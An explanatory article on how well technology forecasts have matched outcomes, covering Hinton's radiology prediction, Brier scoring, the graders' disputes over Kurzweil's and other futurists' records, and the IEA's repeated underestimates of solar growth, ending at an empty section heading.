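# How confident technology timelines have compared with what happened

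## What does it mean for a technology timeline to be well calibrated?

A technology timeline is a forecast of when a technology will reach a stated level of performance, cost or use. It might give the year a fusion plant will first sell electricity, or the year a computer will first read X-rays as well as a doctor. Futurists, companies, government agencies and scientists have all published such forecasts, and enough of the dates have passed for researchers to compare them with what happened. Much of the interest is in techno-optimists, a neutral term here for people who expect technology to arrive or spread sooner than most of their contemporaries do. A forecaster is well calibrated when the confidence behind the forecasts matches how often they come true, which is harder to check than whether a single date was right.

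### A dated prediction from 2016

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists "within five years", then added that it might take ten. A trainee radiologist who quoted his remarks in The New Republic in 2024 knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

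Hinton's five-year deadline passed in 2021 and his ten-year deadline in 2026. Over the decade, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10%, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and the country has a shortage of them. Hinton now calls his forecast a "bad prediction" and says he was "way early". In the interview *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he gives two reasons for the error. Hospitals did more scans when AI made them cheaper to read, and he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only interpreted images. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually.

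The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would do radiologists' diagnostic work from his advice to stop training them. The advice looks bad by any measure, but the prediction is harder to grade. Knowable Magazine credits AI with matching or exceeding radiologists' performance. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports more mixed results from RadLE 2.0, a test of 200 cases that deducts points for confident mistakes. Radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000, and the best of 16 AI models scored 758. On accuracy alone, the best model came almost level. Someone grading Hinton's ten-year date could therefore pass or fail it depending on the test they chose, and the same difficulty affects the scorecards of famous futurists.

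Hinton did not give a probability either. "Completely obvious" sounds like 99%, but "it might be 10 years" suggests he was less sure. Without a number, nobody can tell whether he was overconfident or made a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong.

### Too early is one fault, too sure is another

Forecasters show optimism bias when, on average, they expect technologies to arrive sooner, cost less or work better than they do. They are overconfident when they state more certainty than their results justify, whether their forecasts are hopeful or gloomy. Everyday speech doesn't distinguish the two, and neither does some of the research. *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, a 2008 review by Moore and Healy, found that about 64% of empirical studies of "overconfidence" had measured people overrating their own performance. Only about 31% had measured excessive certainty, which Moore and Healy call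 overprecision. A person can have one without the other, such as a student who is far too sure of having failed an exam.

An invented example shows how the faults combine. Four forecasters predict when the same ten inventions will arrive, all of them decades away. For each invention, each forecaster gives a median date, which they think is as likely to be too early as too late, and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true date.

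| Forecaster | Median dates, on average | Width of each 90% range | Arrivals inside the range | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 years too early | 2 years either side | 2 of 10 | optimistic and overconfident |
| Bill | 4 years too late | 2 years either side | 3 of 10 | pessimistic and overconfident |
| Cora | right | 2 years either side | 4 of 10 | unbiased and overconfident |
| Dan | 4 years too early | 9 years either side | 9 of 10 | optimistic, not overconfident |

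Bill was far too confident in his forecast, which predicted slower progress than occurred. People tend to overlook cases like his because expecting slow progress sounds cautious.

Cora's medians are good, but her ranges are too narrow. Four inventions arrived before her median dates (by 7, 5, 4 and 1 years), one arrived exactly on time, and five arrived after (by 1, 1, 4, 5 and 6 years). The early and late errors cancel out, so her medians show no overall bias. But only four inventions arrived within her ranges, which extended two years either side of the median. To include nine of the ten, the ranges needed to extend six years either side.

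Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's ranges. For 90% ranges it should be about 90%, and Cora's is 40%. Real people do about as badly. In the studies that Moore and Healy cite, 90% ranges for quantities such as the length of the Nile contained the right answer less than half the time. Specialists who estimate technology costs have given narrow ranges too.

Good coverage alone doesn't prove much, though. Dan's coverage is perfect because his ranges are eighteen years wide, but his median dates are as bad as Ann's.

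### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts give a probability that something will happen by a given date. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 90% of the events they gave a 90% probability happen, and the same holds for every other probability.

Suppose, in another invented case, that someone gives ten events a 90% chance each and six of them happen. The stated confidence was 90% and the hit rate, the share judged correct, was 60%. The usual way to put a single number on such a record is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts. For each forecast, take the probability p and subtract the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Square the result, then average over all N forecasts:

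Brier score = (1/N) × the sum of (p − o)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If a forecaster gives ten events a 90% chance each and six happen, each hit adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each miss adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.33. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and answering 60% would have scored 0.24. If nine of the ten events had happened, the 90% forecasts would have scored 0.09.

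Squaring the errors rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. Suppose an event has a true chance q and the forecaster says p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. If the score used plain distances instead of squares, the forecaster would do best by always answering 0 or 100%. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself".

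Published Brier scores come in two versions, so comparing them requires knowing which version each uses. Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his worst possible score was 2, compared with 1 for the newer, one-probability version above. His example of ten rain forecasts scored 0.19, which would be about 0.095 on the newer scale.

*The Brier score and its decomposition*, a tutorial by Kolassa, shows how to split a Brier score into three parts. Reliability is the penalty for probabilities that don't match the observed frequencies. Uncertainty is the difficulty of the questions, which is greatest when about half the events happen. Resolution is the credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and it is subtracted from the other two. In the invented case, reliability is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and resolution is zero because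 every event got the same probability, so the score is again 0.33. A poor score may therefore only mean that the questions were hard, and a perfectly calibrated forecaster can be of little use. For example, someone who knows that it rains on three days in ten and says 30% every morning is well calibrated in the long run, but the forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

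If every question in a timeline asks whether something will exist by a given year, and every answer is a high probability, then fewer hits than expected could mean the forecaster was too optimistic or too certain. Checking low-probability forecasts can show which. Events given a 10% chance will happen less than 10% of the time if the forecaster is merely too optimistic, but more often, perhaps 30% of the time, if the forecaster is too certain in both directions.

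### Dates without probabilities

Most famous predictions give a date, such as "by 2030", without a probability. Calibration compares confidence with results, so it can't be assessed from a date alone. One person who says "by 2030" might mean a 55% chance and another 99%. If 2030 passes and nothing has happened, the Brier score for that question is about 0.30 for the first person and 0.98 for the second, even though they stated the same forecast. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) looked at past forecasting exercises with horizons of ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence and often worded their predictions too loosely to judge.

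Forecasts that give only a date, without a probability, can still be checked for bias if there are enough of them. The simplest measure is the timing ratio, the time a technology actually took divided by the time predicted. If a forecaster in 2010 expected a product in five years and it took ten, the ratio is 10 ÷ 5 = 2. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exact, above 1 means the technology arrived late, and below 1 means it arrived early. If one product took twice as long as predicted (2) and another took half as long (0.5), the ordinary average is 1.25, which looks late although the errors are equal and opposite. The geometric mean avoids this (here it is the square root of 2 × 0.5, which is 1), as does the median when there are many forecasts.

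Another check is to count how many forecasts came true. Say a forecaster has published twenty dates without probabilities, and only five of the technologies arrived on time. "By 2030" presumably means "more likely than not by 2030", so we would expect at least ten of the twenty to arrive on time. If the outcomes were independent, an unbiased forecaster would do this badly only about 2% of the time. That is decent evidence of optimism bias, but we can't tell from it whether the forecaster would have claimed 60% or 99% confidence.

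The timing ratio for Hinton's forecast isn't known yet. He has since restated his 2016 forecast as saying that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. Ten years later they still read them, so the ratio is at least 2. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he said AI would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. If that is right, the total wait will be 17 to 22 years, and the ratio will be between 3.4 and 4.4.

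### Forecasts that are not yet due

Hinton's revised date falls between 2033 and 2038, so nobody can grade it, or any other recent long-range forecast, in 2026. Statisticians call this censoring, which means that observation stops before the event has had time to happen. If someone made ten five-year forecasts and ten twenty-year forecasts in 2016, only the five-year ones can be graded in 2026. Using that record to judge the twenty-year forecasts assumes that skill at short range carries over. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, gave a similar caveat when it graded its own staff's predictions, noting that the forecasts it had scored were not necessarily representative of all those it had made.

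Censoring also distorts the grades of the long forecasts that are included. A question such as "will this happen before 2036?" can resolve as yes on any day, but it cannot resolve as no until 2036. A set of questions that have already resolved therefore includes the early yeses and leaves out the pending noes. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) documents this in the question sets that researchers use to test AI systems as forecasters. One set, limited to questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", and at least 3.8% of its questions were there only because the event had come early. In another set, at least 10% of the questions were trivial to answer for anyone who knew when they had resolved. Grading only resolved questions makes people who expect fast change look more accurate than they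 are, because a forecast of "not before 2036" can already have been proved wrong but cannot yet have been proved right.

Timing ratios are distorted in the same way. Suppose a forecaster expected ten technologies to arrive in five years. After ten years, six have arrived, taking six years on average, and four have not. The six that arrived have an average ratio of 1.2, which looks like a small delay. The other four will have ratios of at least 2, so the average for all ten will be at least 1.52. A fair way to handle this is to select forecasts by their due date, regardless of outcome, and record the unfinished ones as "at least 2". Another is to report the median, which can be calculated as long as more than half of the technologies have arrived.

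### Outcomes that share a cause

Most of the arithmetic so far treats forecasts as independent, but technology forecasts often aren't. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten electric vehicles a 90% chance of becoming affordable, and all ten will if batteries get cheap but none will if they don't. If there is a 90% chance that batteries get cheap, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, yet there is a one in ten chance that all ten forecasts fail together. If the outcomes were independent, that chance would be one in ten billion, so a reader who assumed independence would judge the forecaster very badly calibrated because of one piece of bad luck. Likewise, ten successes that all follow from cheap batteries are closer to one success than to ten as evidence of good calibration.

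Partial dependence has milder effects. By a standard formula, n outcomes with an average correlation of r count as about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. Ten outcomes count as about 3.6 if the correlation is 0.2, and as fewer than 2 if it is 0.5.

Forecasters' errors also share causes, because forecasters read the same papers and make the same assumptions. Richard Sutton, another leading AI researcher, was on the stage in 2016 and, according to The Decoder, agreed with Hinton about radiologists. Gans recalls no pushback from him or from Yoshua Bengio, the third researcher there, and articles announcing the end of radiology followed for years. Most of these predictions rested on the idea that a machine able to read the images could do the job, so in a list of failed AI predictions they are better counted as close to one error than as separate misses.

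## How accurate were the famous futurists, and why do their scorecards disagree?

More people have graded the predictions of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, than those of almost any other futurist. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. He bases the forecasts on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that the price, performance and capacity of information technology improve exponentially whatever happens in politics or the economy. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 127 of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct, or 86%. He was still quoting that figure to Fortune (2017).

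Earlier in 2010, Kurzweil had counted 108 predictions in the same book and scored himself higher, at 94%. John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, reported and disputed that score in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010).

Other graders are much less generous. The Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong split Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited volunteers through Reddit and LessWrong, an online forum with a strong interest in AI. Nine people returned 531 verdicts, each rating a statement as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports that 42% of the verdicts were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. For a separate group, from the volunteering site Youtopia, the figures were 30% and 57%. In 2020 Armstrong ran another round, in which 34 volunteers graded 105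 statements about 2019. In 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu published a long review of futurists that put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7%.

| Grader | Predictions | Statements | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | for 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | for 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers, 2013 | for 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers, 2013 | for 2009 | 171 | 30% |
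| Armstrong's volunteers, 2020 | for 2019 | 105 | 24% |
| Luu, 2022 | due between 1985 and 2019 | 59 | 7% |

The three volunteer rows combine "true" and "weakly true".

### From 86% to 7%

Predictions that came true late explain little of the gap. Kurzweil's 127 correct predictions include 12 that he called "essentially correct", meaning that they came true within a few years of 2009. Without them, his score is 78%. He defends counting them by saying that the book made its predictions by decade, not by year. Armstrong was also fairly lenient about dates. He told his volunteers to accept anything that had happened by the end of 2011, because he thought Kurzweil had forced many of his predictions into a ten-year format.

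The choice of grader matters far more. Kurzweil rated 78% of his predictions in one chapter correct, while Armstrong's volunteers rated 42% of the same chapter true, including statements they thought only weakly true. Much of the gap comes from vague wording. Kurzweil had predicted that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and clipped iPods to their sleeves. Armstrong asked his volunteers to judge the words as a reader in 1999 would have understood them, and to give no benefit of the doubt.

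Volunteer graders aren't neutral either. The Youtopia group worked from nearly the same instructions and came out 12 points lower. One commenter on Armstrong's results suggested that Kurzweil thinks new technologies are more widespread than they are, while the volunteers may not know what is already on the market. Both could be true. The commenter proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to grade again, which would help to separate the two explanations.

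Graders also disagree about what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's volunteers graded this as two statements. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, a 50% hit rate on what most readers would call a single failed prediction. Kurzweil also predicted that people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu graded this as one prediction and marked it wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived. Split into four, it would have scored one out of four. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score, because when three statements depend on a fourth that fails, one miss becomes four.

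The 7% also comes from a different list of predictions. Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions in support of the 86%, so Luu graded that list. It mixes predictions for 2009 with older ones and with predictions for 2019, which Kurzweil made twenty years ahead. The 2019 predictions scored much worse with every grader. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, reported in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) that 52% of the verdicts in Armstrong's second round were flatly "false". The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements, judging them all false. All five were about virtual reality or three-dimensional images convincing enough to stand in for physical presence, so they are closer to one error than to five, like the electric vehicle forecasts that all depend on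 cheap batteries.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about half-right answers. Only 12% of the verdicts for 2019 were plain "true", and another 12% were "weakly true". Luu thinks even the first 12% is misleading, because it is a share of votes, not of predictions, and volunteers could skip statements. He averaged the grades for each statement, with 1 for true and 5 for false, and found that only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". This test is demanding. A statement that 29 of 34 graders call true and the other five call false averages 1.6 and fails. A critic of Luu's who reran the data found 6 true statements by the median grade and 14 by the most common grade. Kurzweil's hit rate for 2019 is therefore 3%, 6%, 12%, 13% or 24%, depending on how one adds up the same votes. Luu's 7% is well within that range, toward the strict end.

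None of these figures adjusts for how easy a prediction was. Armstrong told his volunteers that "computers will get faster" counts as a true prediction, because many things look obvious only in hindsight. In the 2019 round, the statement with the best average grade was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Luu also gave Kurzweil credit for safe predictions, such as the wide use of cochlear implants, but he thinks that nearly all the correct predictions were safe ones and that the bold ones failed.

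IEEE Spectrum makes a similar complaint about Kurzweil's most admired success, his 1990 forecast of a society that works and shops online. The French government had been handing out free terminals for Minitel, a national online service, since 1981, and about three million were in use by 1987. But the prediction may have been harder to make outside France. Nobody asked a sample of engineers in 1999 to judge Kurzweil's list, so we can't know how well an informed contemporary would have scored. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, called the predictions surprisingly good and Kurzweil's assessment of them very inaccurate, but the second judgement is much better supported than the first.

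### Were three-dimensional chips "commonly used" in 2009?

Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips, which stack layers of circuitry on top of each other, would be commonly used by 2009.

A lenient rule might count a technology as in common use if ordinary products contain it. Kurzweil marked his prediction about three-dimensional chips correct on roughly this basis, because manufacturers used vertical stacking in most of the image sensors and tiny mechanical sensors they made. A strict rule might require a large share of all chips to be three-dimensional. The prediction failed by that rule, and Rennie graded it wrong in IEEE Spectrum. He cited a 2008 market survey that expected such devices to make up about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest of the semiconductor market, but not until 2015.

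Kurzweil and Rennie largely agree on the facts but disagree about how many chips it takes to satisfy the word "commonly". Kurzweil's report cites a 6% forecast for 2015 as evidence that the technology is on its way. Allowing a few more years might change the verdict again, since Rennie expected the chips to be widespread by then.

The lenient rule is flawed because a forecast can pass it almost as soon as somebody sells the product. Kurzweil also counted his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye as correct, noting that he had never said they would be common. Luu responds to this sort of defence by pointing out that pilots were already wearing head-mounted displays in 1999. If a few specialist users are enough, the prediction was already true on the day Kurzweil published it, so it can't show whether he was good at predicting timing.

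### Luu's other futurists

Luu wanted to find out which methods of prediction work. To avoid choosing his own examples, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and dropped six people, among them Stephen Hawking, whose predictions were mostly too distant to grade. Only three of the remaining eight had made enough concrete predictions for him to calculate the percentage that were right. Kurzweil scored 7%. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the first half or so of his 1997 book *Visions*, and the business author Patrick Dixon scored 10% on *Futurewise*, from 1998.

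The rest were harder to score. Luu found no correct predictions from the designer Buckminster Fuller, the social theorist Jacque Fresco or the physicist Gerard O'Neill, but only a handful of each man's predictions had come due. O'Neill had expected many space colonies by about 2010. Most predictions by John Naisbitt and Alvin Toffler, who wrote the bestsellers *Megatrends* and *Future Shock*, were too vague to grade.

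For comparison, Luu added some people he remembered as having been right. The programmer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about computing in 2004, mostly for the next five to ten years. Luu gave him 4.5 out of 9 as written, and 7 or 8 if getting the direction right counts. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 bets out of 23, largely by taking the safe side when other people made rash claims. Microsoft's internal memos from the 1990s gave no clear dates, so Luu couldn't score them, but he thinks they described the coming importance of the web very accurately.

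Luu argues that the poor predictors did badly because they applied one or two big ideas to every subject, knew most of the subjects superficially and never studied their own misses. His best example is life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year and would be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. The actual rate was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Kurzweil had rounded the rate up and then assumed that it would increase, but Luu points out that the long-run curve was straight or flattening.

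Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but he wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005.

Luu looked briefly at a few pessimists and found that they did no better. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* in 1968 by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and later changed this to "the 1970s and 1980s". Luu notes that his own conclusions resemble those of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied a different kind of forecaster.

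The account is plausible, but the evidence for its explanation of success is thin. Luu picked the successful predictors because he already knew they had been successful, which he says could bias the comparison. Expertise doesn't guarantee success either. Steve Ballmer had as much information as anyone at Microsoft when he said that the iPhone had no chance of a significant market share. Luu was also the only grader, and he didn't look up a few of Kurzweil's predictions because he had already found the record so poor. Those few could not have made Kurzweil's score good, but the same habit could bias a grader's results in closer cases.

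### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Karnofsky instead wanted to grade people who had thought about future technology but weren't famous for having been right about it. He chose the three best-known science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century: Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a small consultancy, spent about eight weeks collecting 475 files of their non-fiction, roughly a third of what they wrote, and extracted every prediction it could find. Graders marked each prediction as correct, as incorrect, or as ambiguous or a near miss. They also rated its difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something with no trend to go on.

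Karnofsky reported results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead and left ambiguous cases out of his hit rates. The next-to-last column below shows the hit rates if those cases count as misses.

| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, ambiguous left out | Hit rate, ambiguous as misses | Hit rate on difficult predictions, ambiguous left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
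| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% (1 of 17) |

Asimov impressed Karnofsky most. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in the works, and Karnofsky thinks this was exactly right. Scientific American's report card noted that in the same forecasts Asimov also expected colonies on the Moon by 2014. How accurate he seems depends on which prediction a reader remembers. In 1949 Clarke predicted robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983. Heinlein expected doctors to conquer cancer, the common cold and tooth decay.

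Karnofsky concludes that the record looks "fine". He rates Asimov as impressive, Heinlein as bad and Clarke as in between, but acknowledges that there is no benchmark for a good score. He also sees a pattern across studies, including one of the 1967 book *The Year 2000*: people often get 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right, but often sound much more confident than that.

### The argument between Karnofsky and Luu

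Karnofsky asked how accurate the futurists were because he had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common reply was that nobody can predict the long-run future. He reasons that if novelists writing off the cuff got a third to a half of their predictions right, then AI forecasts that took thousands of hours and came with explicit probabilities deserve to be taken seriously, even if they turn out to be no better than the novelists'.

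Luu replied that Karnofsky rounds up at every stage, and that near misses should be counted in the total as misses. He also found that some statements Arb had marked as clearly right were, in his view, not predictions. One was that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity, and another was a string of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. Arb had remarked that the predictions were usually vague and rarely gave both a year and a measurable result. Luu concludes that we can't learn much about precise forecasts from the futurists' hit rates.

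Luu objects to the AI forecasts themselves because stating a probability doesn't help if the number comes from a guess. Karnofsky relied partly on Bio Anchors, a report that used the amount of computing powerful AI might need to estimate when it would arrive. That date depends heavily on how much cheaper computing becomes, and Luu thinks the report's estimate of the price drop came from "thin air".

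One critic of Luu objected that if everything short of "true" counts as false, a prediction that came true a year late gets the same grade as one that never came true. That rule is right for settling a bet, but it loses information about how well a forecaster can see what is coming. Another critic noted that Luu blames futurists for being too certain but refuses to grade any prediction that says "may". The critic later dropped most of this complaint, because a "may" can't be wrong and a forecaster who wants credit for being unsure can give a probability. Luu had also misread how sensitive the Bio Anchors result was, attributing a jump from 34% to 52% to a sixfold increase in computing when it took nearly a thousandfold increase. A defender of the report, who disclosed being married to its author, pointed this out, and Luu corrected it. The defender also argued that physics and past trends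 limit how wrong the hardware estimate could be.

Karnofsky's data support the modest claim that thoughtful people sometimes correctly predict specific, non-obvious things about technology decades ahead. They provide very little evidence about timing, because most of the predictions had no date, and Arb gave those the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Karnofsky also chose not to have Arb record how confident the writers were, so nobody can check their calibration. A hit rate of 45% on undated statements is weak support for a forecast that gives a 50% chance of powerful AI by a particular year.

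Luu's data bear on timing, and the dated predictions of the futurists he could score mostly failed when read literally. Kurzweil's 86% is not credible under any rule that an outsider has applied. But strict grading gives no credit for getting the direction right, so it can't show that these people had no idea where technology was heading. Yegge's jump from 50% to around 80% shows how much that credit can matter.

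The two sides disagree less about Kurzweil than their tone suggests. Karnofsky calls him "too aggressive overall, but with some notable hits". *Futurism's Track Record*, a short post based on a reading of many old forecasts, similarly describes futurists in general as often better than the educated opinion of their day at judging what would become possible, but often too optimistic about when.

### Predictions due in the 2020s

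Several of Kurzweil's predictions have come due since Luu's review, or soon will. According to Wikipedia's list, he predicted that nanotechnology-based flying cars would be on the market by 2026. They aren't, though a lenient grader could point to the small electric aircraft that a few companies now build. In 1999 Kurzweil expected life expectancy to pass 100 by 2019 and to reach 120 by 2029. The first prediction failed by a wide margin, and the second will too.

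In 2001 he forecast that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he was saying 2029, so the date had slipped by 18 years in 15 years. If the new date is right, the timing ratio for the original forecast will be 2.8, and it is already at least 2.5.

Kurzweil's software forecasts have done better. He predicted that by 2019 computers would be making their own art and music in every field of the arts. In 2022 Luu graded this as not even close for 2019, which was fair. But image and music generators reached a mass audience within about four or five years of the deadline, a timing ratio of only about 1.2 on a twenty-year forecast. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed the same pattern in 2020, writing that his hardware and biology forecasts had gone badly while several about software, such as live captioning and translation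 apps, had come true in the previous few years.

Kurzweil may be about a decade early on everything, in which case most of his 2019 predictions should hold by 2029, or he may expect things to happen twice as fast as they do, in which case they won't hold until 2039. The difference matters for his longer forecasts, because the first error would stay at ten years and the second would grow with the length of the forecast. Grading Armstrong's 105 statements again in 2029 would be a good test of which is right. Kurzweil has also long predicted human-level AI for 2029, a date he repeated in his 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

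## Why did the International Energy Agency keep underestimating solar power?

Most futurists whose records can be graded expected technology too soon. The International Energy Agency (IEA), a Paris-based organisation that advises governments on energy, made the opposite mistake about solar power for about twenty years. In edition after edition of the widely used annual *World Energy Outlook*, IEA analysts projected that the world would keep installing roughly as much solar power each year as it already did. By 2025 the world was installing about five times as much as in 2019.

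The usual measure of the solar industry's growth is annual additions, the capacity of the panels installed in a year, in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt of panels produces about as much power as a large nuclear reactor, but only in full sun. If annual additions stay constant, the world's stock of panels still rises, but the industry has stopped growing.

Solar capacity can be measured as the direct current (DC) that panels produce or as the alternating current (AC) that inverters convert it into for the grid. The DC figure is larger because developers usually fit more panel capacity than the inverter can handle. For 2025 the IEA counted nearly 370 GW of new solar in China, while China's energy administration counted a little over 315 GW in AC terms, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA* (2026). The choice of measure can therefore change a count by about 17%, which is too little to explain the IEA's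 older errors but enough to make its recent ones hard to measure. *Trends in Photovoltaic Applications 2025* (de l'Épine, 2025) gives the world's additions in 2024 as a range, 553 to 601 GW DC, because it is unclear which measure some countries report.

### Hoekstra's chart

Auke Hoekstra, an electric-vehicle specialist at Eindhoven University of Technology, plotted the world's actual solar additions against the projections from successive Outlooks. His chart covered 13 editions over 16 years, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017). Actual additions climb steeply. Each projection starts higher than the last, because the analysts had put in the latest data, but then runs flat or dips. Hoekstra concluded that since 2002 the Outlook had always assumed that the sector "would hardly grow or even contract".

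In early 2016, for example, the IEA projected that the world would add 50 GW a year, with growth levelling out and starting to decline in 2017, according to ScienceAlert. The IEA then reported in *Solar PV grew faster than any other fuel in 2016* (2017) that new solar capacity had grown by 50% in 2016. In the main scenario of its 2018 Outlook, annual additions fell gradually to 90 GW by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), but the world added 605 GW in 2025.

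The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey, who calls Hoekstra a colleague, looked at how the IEA got these lines. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, he compared three scenarios from the 2017 and 2018 editions:

- In the Current Policies Scenario, governments let their support for solar lapse when it expires.
- In the New Policies Scenario, the one on Hoekstra's chart, they renew it.
- In the Sustainable Development Scenario, they do more.

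In the 2017 edition, renewing the policies almost doubled projected annual installations by 2040. In the 2018 edition, renewing them raised projected installations by about half. Stronger policies roughly doubled the projections again in both editions. Koomey inferred that the IEA treated policy as the main driver of solar growth, and perhaps the only one.

The IEA's thirteen flat projections rested on the same assumption, so they amount to little more than one error. But its analysts saw how each projection had turned out before they made the next, which makes the repetition harder to excuse than a single bad forecast.

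### Constant additions and compound growth

Suppose the world adds 100 GW of solar this year. The table shows what happens over the next ten years if additions stay constant, grow by 10% a year or grow by 25% a year.

| Growth in annual additions | Added in year 1 | Added in year 5 | Added in year 10 | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 GW | 100 GW | 100 GW | 1,000 GW |
| 10% a year | 110 GW | 161 GW | 259 GW | 1,753 GW |
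| 25% a year | 125 GW | 305 GW | 931 GW | 4,157 GW |

If the true growth rate is 25%, the flat projection is only 20% too low after one year, and an analyst could put that down to an unusually good year for solar. After ten years it is 89% too low. Each new edition started from the latest figure, so the IEA never had to face the ten-year error directly, and anyone who compared only the newest Outlook with the newest data saw a modest miss each time. Hoekstra's chart was useful because it also showed the old projections.

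Actual growth was faster than in the table's last row. By the IEA's count, annual solar additions rose from 109 GW in 2019 to 605 GW in 2025, an average increase of 33% a year.

Koomey thought the flat line was inconsistent even without hindsight. Each time the world doubles its cumulative production of solar panels, their cost falls by 20 to 25%. The world had about 500 GW of panels in 2018. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years would bring that to 2,500 GW, a little over two doublings, so panels would cost 40 to 50% less. It is hard to see why annual sales would stay flat as panels became that much cheaper. Koomey also asked why, if policy had caused a decade of rapid growth, keeping the same policy would stop it.

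Koomey suggested that the IEA's model might contain arbitrary limits on how much wind and solar power a grid can absorb. He had helped find such limits in the model that the US government's energy forecasters used around 1999. He recalled three layers of them, which kept wind power out even when the researchers simulated high carbon taxes. His suggestion about the IEA is only a guess, and he noted that it was unclear why such limits would take effect in the first year of a projection, when they plainly weren't restraining real-world growth.

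### The forecast for 2020

In the spring of 2020, early in the pandemic, the IEA forecast that solar additions would fall by about 17%, from 109 GW in 2019 to somewhat over 90 GW in 2020. Additions instead rose by 23%, to almost 135 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records* (2021). BloombergNEF, an energy research company, estimated 141 GW. The IEA had forecast 167 GW of additions for all renewable energy, and the world installed 280 GW.

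The pessimism was understandable, because few people in the spring of 2020 knew whether the pandemic would close construction sites. Chinese developers were also rushing to finish projects before subsidies ended, which pushed up the total. But the next forecast was low too, and by then the IEA knew about both. In May 2021 it raised its forecast of wind and solar growth by 25% from six months earlier, as Evans (2021) reported in *'Exceptional new normal'*, but it still expected only 145 GW of new solar in 2021, about 7% more than in 2020. The world installed around 174 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA report*.

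### Scenarios and forecasts

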